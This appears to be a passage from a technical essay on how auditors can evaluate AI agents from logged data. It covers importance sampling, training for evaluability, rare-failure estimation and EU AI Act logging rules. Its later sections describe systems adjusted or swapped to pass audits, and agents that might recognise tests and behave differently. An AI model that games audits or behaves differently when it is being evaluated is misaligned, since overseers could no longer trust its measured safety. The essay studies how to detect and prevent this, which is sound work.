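Other methods change the weights. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) shrinks them by raising them to a power, as Tomczak and colleagues did, and chooses the highest power that meets a target effective sample size. The shrunken weights are exact for a policy between the old model and the new one, so they are useful for learning but would give a misleading estimate of the new model's value.

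Fakoor and colleagues' method comes closer to changing the policy for the sake of the data. If the effective sample size is 80%, the method caps each token's weight at 0.8 and adds a penalty of strength 0.2 for differing from the model that wrote the responses. In one experiment, the reward under a standard method peaked at 0.54 and fell below 0.1 eleven steps later, while the reward under their method stayed above 0.49 for the next 19 steps. In another experiment, the standard method with its best setting did better than theirs on every test. They ran each configuration only once.

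Their measure averages over tokens, so it doesn't fall as responses get longer. A result of 80% can look good even if whole-response weights are useless. Under the normal distribution used earlier, 80% for single tokens would mean that 1,000-token responses kept about one part in 10⁹⁷ of their value.

All these methods compare the model with a recent copy of itself, and the copy keeps changing. Suppose each update typically shifts the logarithms of the token ratios by 0.001, always in the same direction. For 1,000-token responses, the effective sample size of logs from one update earlier is 99.9% of their actual number, but after 100 updates the figure for the original model's logs is only 0.0045%. A training run can therefore have a high effective sample size at every step and still produce a model that nobody can evaluate from the original logs.

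### What training for evaluability would require

To make a language-model agent evaluable by importance sampling, a developer would have to choose a fixed set of logs with correct probabilities and penalise the variance of whole-episode weights against those logs. The penalty would restrict the agent's wording as well as its decisions, although most differences in wording don't affect the result.

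Applying the penalty only to the agent's choice of tool or command would be less restrictive. If an agent makes ten choices and the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2, the logs keep about 67% of their value, however much text the agent writes in between. The logging software would have to draw each choice from a short list and record its probability. An analyst could then run the new agent several times in each logged situation, without carrying out its choices, to estimate how often it picks each option. This works only if the result depends on the choice and not on the agent's other text, so it would suit an agent that picks from a menu of database queries better than one that writes programs. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest that logs may still be useful for short outputs and choices between tools.

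A developer could instead penalise the gap between an evaluator's estimate and the agent's real return, as Deshmukh and colleagues do. If the evaluator is a cheap judge, this would require expensive grades throughout training. Grading 64 answers at each of 400 updates would take 25,600 grades, which is affordable if another language model provides them but not if specialists do.

A penalty based on a simulator's estimates would be only as useful as those estimates. In the ALFWorld test, the estimated success rate stayed near 0.78 whatever the agent did. Penalizing the gap between that estimate and the agent's actual success rate would mostly encourage the agent to raise its success rate towards 0.78, which the ordinary reward already does. It would do little to make better agents easier to distinguish from worse ones.

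None of the language-model papers discussed here trains an agent so that a fixed set of logs gives a more accurate estimate of its value. Pei and colleagues came closest in their sepsis study, where they adjusted a language-model policy to suit the logs, but only after training. Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments didn't involve language models, so they don't show how much performance a language-model agent would lose if trained for more accurate evaluation.

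## What an auditor gains

An auditor who can't rely on the developer's estimator needs an independent estimate, with a margin of error that allows for bias as well as chance. To judge safety, the auditor also needs evidence about harms too rare to affect the average much.

The evaluator that Deshmukh and colleagues train alongside the agent doesn't meet these needs. It learns from the developer's own training runs and predicts only average return, with no margin of error.

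### What a direct trial would cost

The simplest alternative is to run the agent and count its successes. With n runs and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), so an auditor needs about 1,070 runs to get within 3 percentage points. If the success rate is near 90%, about 380 runs are enough. A margin of 1 point takes nine times as many runs. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on episode length or whether anyone recorded propensities.

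An auditor can need far more logs than fresh runs to reach the same accuracy. In the earlier 20-step example, the logging policy took the agent's action 80% of the time at each step, and it took 87 logs to match one fresh run. Matching the trial of 1,070 runs would therefore take about 93,000 logs. If training moved the agent towards actions that the logging policy took 95% of the time, about 3,000 logs would be enough. Any auditor who applied importance sampling to those logs would benefit, whatever evaluator the developer had used.

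Whether this matters depends on what a run involves. For an agent that drafts letters, 1,070 supervised runs might take a few days, but in intensive care they would mean treating 1,070 patients.

### Applying standard estimators to a penalised agent

One experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues comes close to testing whether an outsider benefits, because they applied the same standard estimators to ordinary agents and to penalised ones. The agent starts near one corner of a square and has to get around two obstacles to a goal near the opposite corner, moving a fifth of the square's width at each step. At every step it loses reward equal to its distance from the goal, and it gets a bonus of 1 for arriving. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The assessment took place in an open field with longer steps, so its dynamics differed from those of deployment.

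Each agent trained for 1,000 updates, with 1,600 deployment steps and 12 assessment steps per update. The penalty had a weight of 0.05 and began after the first 100 updates. The table shows the average absolute error over 30 random seeds, with standard errors.

| Estimator | Ordinary agents | Penalised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 4.03 ± 0.29 | 4.13 ± 0.27 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.11 ± 0.06 | 1.97 ± 0.07 |
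| Doubly robust | 2.31 ± 0.02 | 2.21 ± 0.02 |
| Co-trained evaluator | – | 1.65 ± 0.18 |

The penalty cost little or nothing in performance. Ordinary agents had an average return of −4.61 (standard error 0.21) and penalised agents −4.78 (0.33).

But it also did little for the standard estimators. If the two sets of runs are independent, the change for fitted Q-evaluation is about a quarter of its standard error, and the improvement for importance sampling is about 1.5 standard errors. The improvement for the doubly robust estimator is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the error fell by only 4%. The co-trained evaluator's error was 16% lower than that of importance sampling on the same agents, but even this difference is only about 1.7 standard errors.

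The standard estimators used deployment episodes logged during training. If each agent's logs came from its own training run, the small improvement could reflect better logs instead of an agent that is easier to evaluate. An auditor would more often have logs from an older system or from human staff, and the decisions in those logs might differ much more from the agent's.

All these errors are large for an agent whose average return is about −4.8. If returns had a standard deviation of 3, the average of 32 fresh runs would typically be off by about 0.5. Those runs would take at most 1,600 steps, the number used in one training update, so an auditor with access to the simulator would do better to run the agent than to rely on logged data.

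### Training for a test that anyone can run

An outsider is more likely to benefit when the developer trains for a fair statistical test. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) train policies for both a large expected improvement over the existing policy and a high ratio of that improvement to its standard error, which makes a policy more likely to pass a significance test. The test uses importance sampling on held-out data with known propensities, and training does not use the outcomes in those data.

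One test of the method used a trial in which a pharmacy chain sent patients one of 22 randomly chosen text messages about flu vaccination, or no message. A model trained on 474,667 patients predicted that sending each patient the message that looked best would increase the vaccination rate by 20%. Among the other 203,429 patients, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. Only about 9,000 of them had received the message this policy would have chosen.

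A policy trained for the test also had an estimated increase of about 3.5%, but passed at the 95% confidence level. It chose at random between messages for about half the patients, so it used more of the test data. Another policy chose at random for every patient and passed at the 99% level, but its estimated improvement was about half as large.

In the earlier two-action example, choosing the better action only some of the time didn't improve the chance of passing such a test. It helps here because patients and messages vary, so the policy can differ most from the logging policy where the benefit is large and outcomes are predictable.

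Bastani and colleagues appear to have picked these two policies after evaluating a range of them on the test data, which makes their significance less convincing. In practice, they recommend choosing one policy before the test.

### The best-looking of many candidates

The same problem arises when a developer submits the best of several agents. Suppose 20 agents all succeed 70% of the time, and the developer tests each one on 1,000 runs and reports the highest score. That score will be about 2.7 percentage points too high on average, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval around it will miss the true rate about 40% of the time. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides a correction for this bias that works even if the agents' results are related.

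A developer may not need the correction. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that someone who only wants to choose the best option gains nothing from knowing its exact value. But an auditor checking whether the agent's success rate meets a required minimum needs an accurate estimate of that rate.

New runs of the chosen agent remove the bias, but new data don't always remove it from a model-based estimate. A policy that scored well because of a model's mistakes will score just as well when the same model evaluates it on new patients. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that splitting the data doesn't correct this kind of error.

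Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, measured how selection affects the use of logs to certify that a system rarely exceeds a limit. A rule that ignored both selection and tuning certified unsafe policies about 10% of the time, although the allowed maximum was 5%. Selecting on one part of the logs and testing on the other is valid, but it took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many logs as correcting for selection on the full set.

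The correction requires fairly little extra data. In one of their simulations, increasing the number of candidates from 2 to 125 raised the number of logs needed from about 15,000 to 27,000. But the auditor has to know how many candidates there were, including any that the developer discarded after seeing their results on the same logs.

### Failures that barely affect the average

Suppose an agent normally earns 50 per episode, but in one episode out of 10,000 it fails badly and earns −1,000. Its true value is about 49.9. A log of 5,000 of its own episodes has about a 61% chance of containing no failures (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The value estimated from such a log would be 50, which is off by only about 0.1, even though the agent would fail about 100 times in a million episodes of real use.

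A penalty on the estimation error would hardly discourage this failure, because the squared error is only about 0.01. But the training method of Deshmukh and colleagues also penalises the variance of returns, which the failure raises by about 110. With β = 0.01, this lowers the objective by 1.1, about ten times the drop in average return. As a side effect, the variance penalty could therefore make the agent safer, provided that failures occur during training.

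An auditor who sees no failures in 5,000 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6 in 10,000. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the logs come from a different policy, the auditor would usually need even more runs.

Auditors can also estimate measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. One is *conditional value-at-risk*, the average return in the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. Suppose one agent always earns 50, while another earns 60 in 95% of episodes and −140 in the rest. Both have a value of 50, but in the worst 5% of episodes the first averages 50 and the second −140.

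Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, estimate such measures from logs of single decisions. For each possible return t, they estimate how often the target policy would earn t or less:

F̂(t) = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ t}

The last factor is 1 if the logged return is at most t and 0 otherwise. An auditor can calculate many risk measures from the whole distribution, and the guarantees hold for all of them at once, so the auditor can choose which measure to report after seeing the logs. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the approach to longer episodes. It proves that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the accuracy of importance sampling's estimate of the distribution by more than a constant factor.

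### How many logs it takes to certify a limit

Bourigault and Bourigault ask whether logs can show that at least 99% of requests stay within a budget. Their method calculates an upper bound on the share of requests that would exceed the budget. If the bound is at most 1%, the policy passes. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", which doesn't mean the policy is unsafe.

They tested this on systems that choose which of five language models should answer each request, with a limit on the cost per request. The table shows roughly how many logs were needed for a 90% chance of certifying at least one of 32 candidates. The columns differ in how many of the logged choices were uniformly random.

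| Required share within budget | All choices random | Half random | One-fifth random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,400 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 3,600 | 8,600 |
| 99% | 8,600 | 16,700 | 50,300 |

The number of logs needed grows roughly in proportion to the largest possible importance weight, which is five times as high in the last column as in the first. Any auditor would therefore need fewer of these logs to certify an agent trained to avoid large weights. The method applies only when the propensities are known and each request involves one decision, so it doesn't cover agents whose weights multiply over many steps.

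If a company discards its raw logs and keeps only weighted totals of the requests that stayed within budget, an auditor can no longer tell which actions caused the rare failures. For the 95% requirement with fully random logs, keeping only these totals raised the number of logged requests needed from 1,900 to 26,700 with the same type of confidence bound.

The fix is to also store each candidate's sum of weights and sum of squared weights. Subtracting the within-budget totals from these gives the totals for the failures without collecting new outcomes.

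### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Language models can produce harmful answers so rarely that ordinary tests miss them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

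Sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model, and correcting for the difference with importance weights, took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. An auditor needs access to the model's internals and output probabilities to do this, so it wouldn't work through an ordinary chat window. Rewording a request could also change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to real use.

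*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a small set of test requests to a much larger number of real ones. Its experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but not cases where users make different kinds of requests from those in the test.

An auditor who can test parts of a system separately also benefits from allocating more runs to the parts that contribute most to bad outcomes. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a pilot study to identify these parts and divides the remaining runs accordingly. This could make a small direct trial much more informative about rare failures, though the pilot has to reveal roughly where those failures come from.

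### Systems adjusted to pass an audit

So far we have assumed that the agent behaves the same way for the auditor as for everyone else. Research on fairness audits covers companies that change a system's answers when they know an auditor is asking. Suppose an auditor checks 500 people from each of two groups and allows a gap of 10 percentage points between their approval rates. If the real gap is 12 points, the company can pass by changing ten of the 1,000 answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) concludes that audits based only on a system's answers can be very fragile for this reason.

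A company could also switch systems after the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a platform that uses a lenient moderation model during an audit and a stricter, possibly biased one afterwards. It proposes that auditors use their own labelled data to check whether the platform's answers are plausible. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) compares the audit answers with a second source that the auditor trusts, even if the two don't match perfectly. It also notes that some models are harder to audit than others when the company can manipulate the answers.

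An auditor could use the same approach to compare an agent's assessment runs with its ordinary work, though these papers don't study agents trained for evaluability. With 200 similar cases of each kind, success rates of 90% in the assessment and 60% in ordinary work would differ by more than seven standard errors.

### What the EU's logging rules require

The European Union's AI Act will require many companies to keep logs, but it doesn't require them to record propensities. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, they must at least include the times of use, the reference database and the people who verified the results. The article doesn't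 mention the probabilities of the actions that a system might have taken.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their designs change significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

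Companies that provide these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organisations that use them. Six months may be too short to capture rare failures. An agent that handles 20 cases a day would log about 3,600 cases in that time, and a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases would have about a 70% chance of not appearing among them.

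Technical standards could add more detail. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes a draft international standard that covers error messages, recovery steps, times and component identifiers. The summary doesn't mention propensities either. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final.

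The EU's AI Office will supervise some systems directly, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order access to these systems, require companies to retain data, and appoint independent auditors. These powers would help an auditor get existing logs, but an order to retain data can't recover probabilities that the system never recorded. A developer who wants outsiders to be able to use importance sampling therefore has to record more than the AI Act explicitly demands.

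### Comparing the safeguards

An auditor can stop a developer from training an agent for a particular estimator by keeping the choice of estimator secret or making it after the agent is finished. This takes almost no extra work, but the auditor should commit to an estimator before seeing any estimates, because choosing among several results would bring back selection bias. Withholding the choice also prevents honest developers from training their agents so that the chosen estimator evaluates them more accurately. They could still improve their agents' overlap with an agreed set of logs, which would make many estimators more accurate.

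Keeping the evaluation method secret matters less when the auditor has randomised data with known propensities and the developer hasn't seen the outcomes. If there is overlap, plain importance sampling is unbiased for any policy trained without those outcomes, even if the developer knows the auditor's exact formula, so Bastani and colleagues can train for the test without making it unfair. If the auditor instead uses a learned model, a developer who knows the model can favour actions that it overrates.

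New logs from the same logging policy may be missing the same kinds of cases as the old logs, such as the untreated patients in the earlier example. An auditor learns more from new data that include some randomly chosen actions, where choosing at random is safe.

A small direct trial is the best check on large errors. If the success rate estimated from the logs is 90% and the true rate is 70%, 100 runs will almost certainly reveal the problem. The trial adds little precision when the estimate from the logs is already good. If that estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of 2 points, combining it with a trial that has a standard error of 5 points reduces the standard error only to about 1.9. A failure that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run would be missed by a 100-run trial about 99% of the time, so the auditor still needs separate tests for rare harm. The trial should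 use real cases where possible, so that the agent can't easily recognise it as a test.

The other checks are more effective if the developer discloses the training penalty. It could tell the auditor which estimator, logs and assessment positions it used, how heavily it weighted the penalty, and how many agents it tried. The auditor could then choose different positions and correct for the number of agents tried. If the developer also provided an agent trained without the penalty, the auditor could apply an independent estimator to both agents and measure whether the penalty made a difference. But disclosure depends on the developer's honesty, so the auditor would still need some data that the developer doesn't control.
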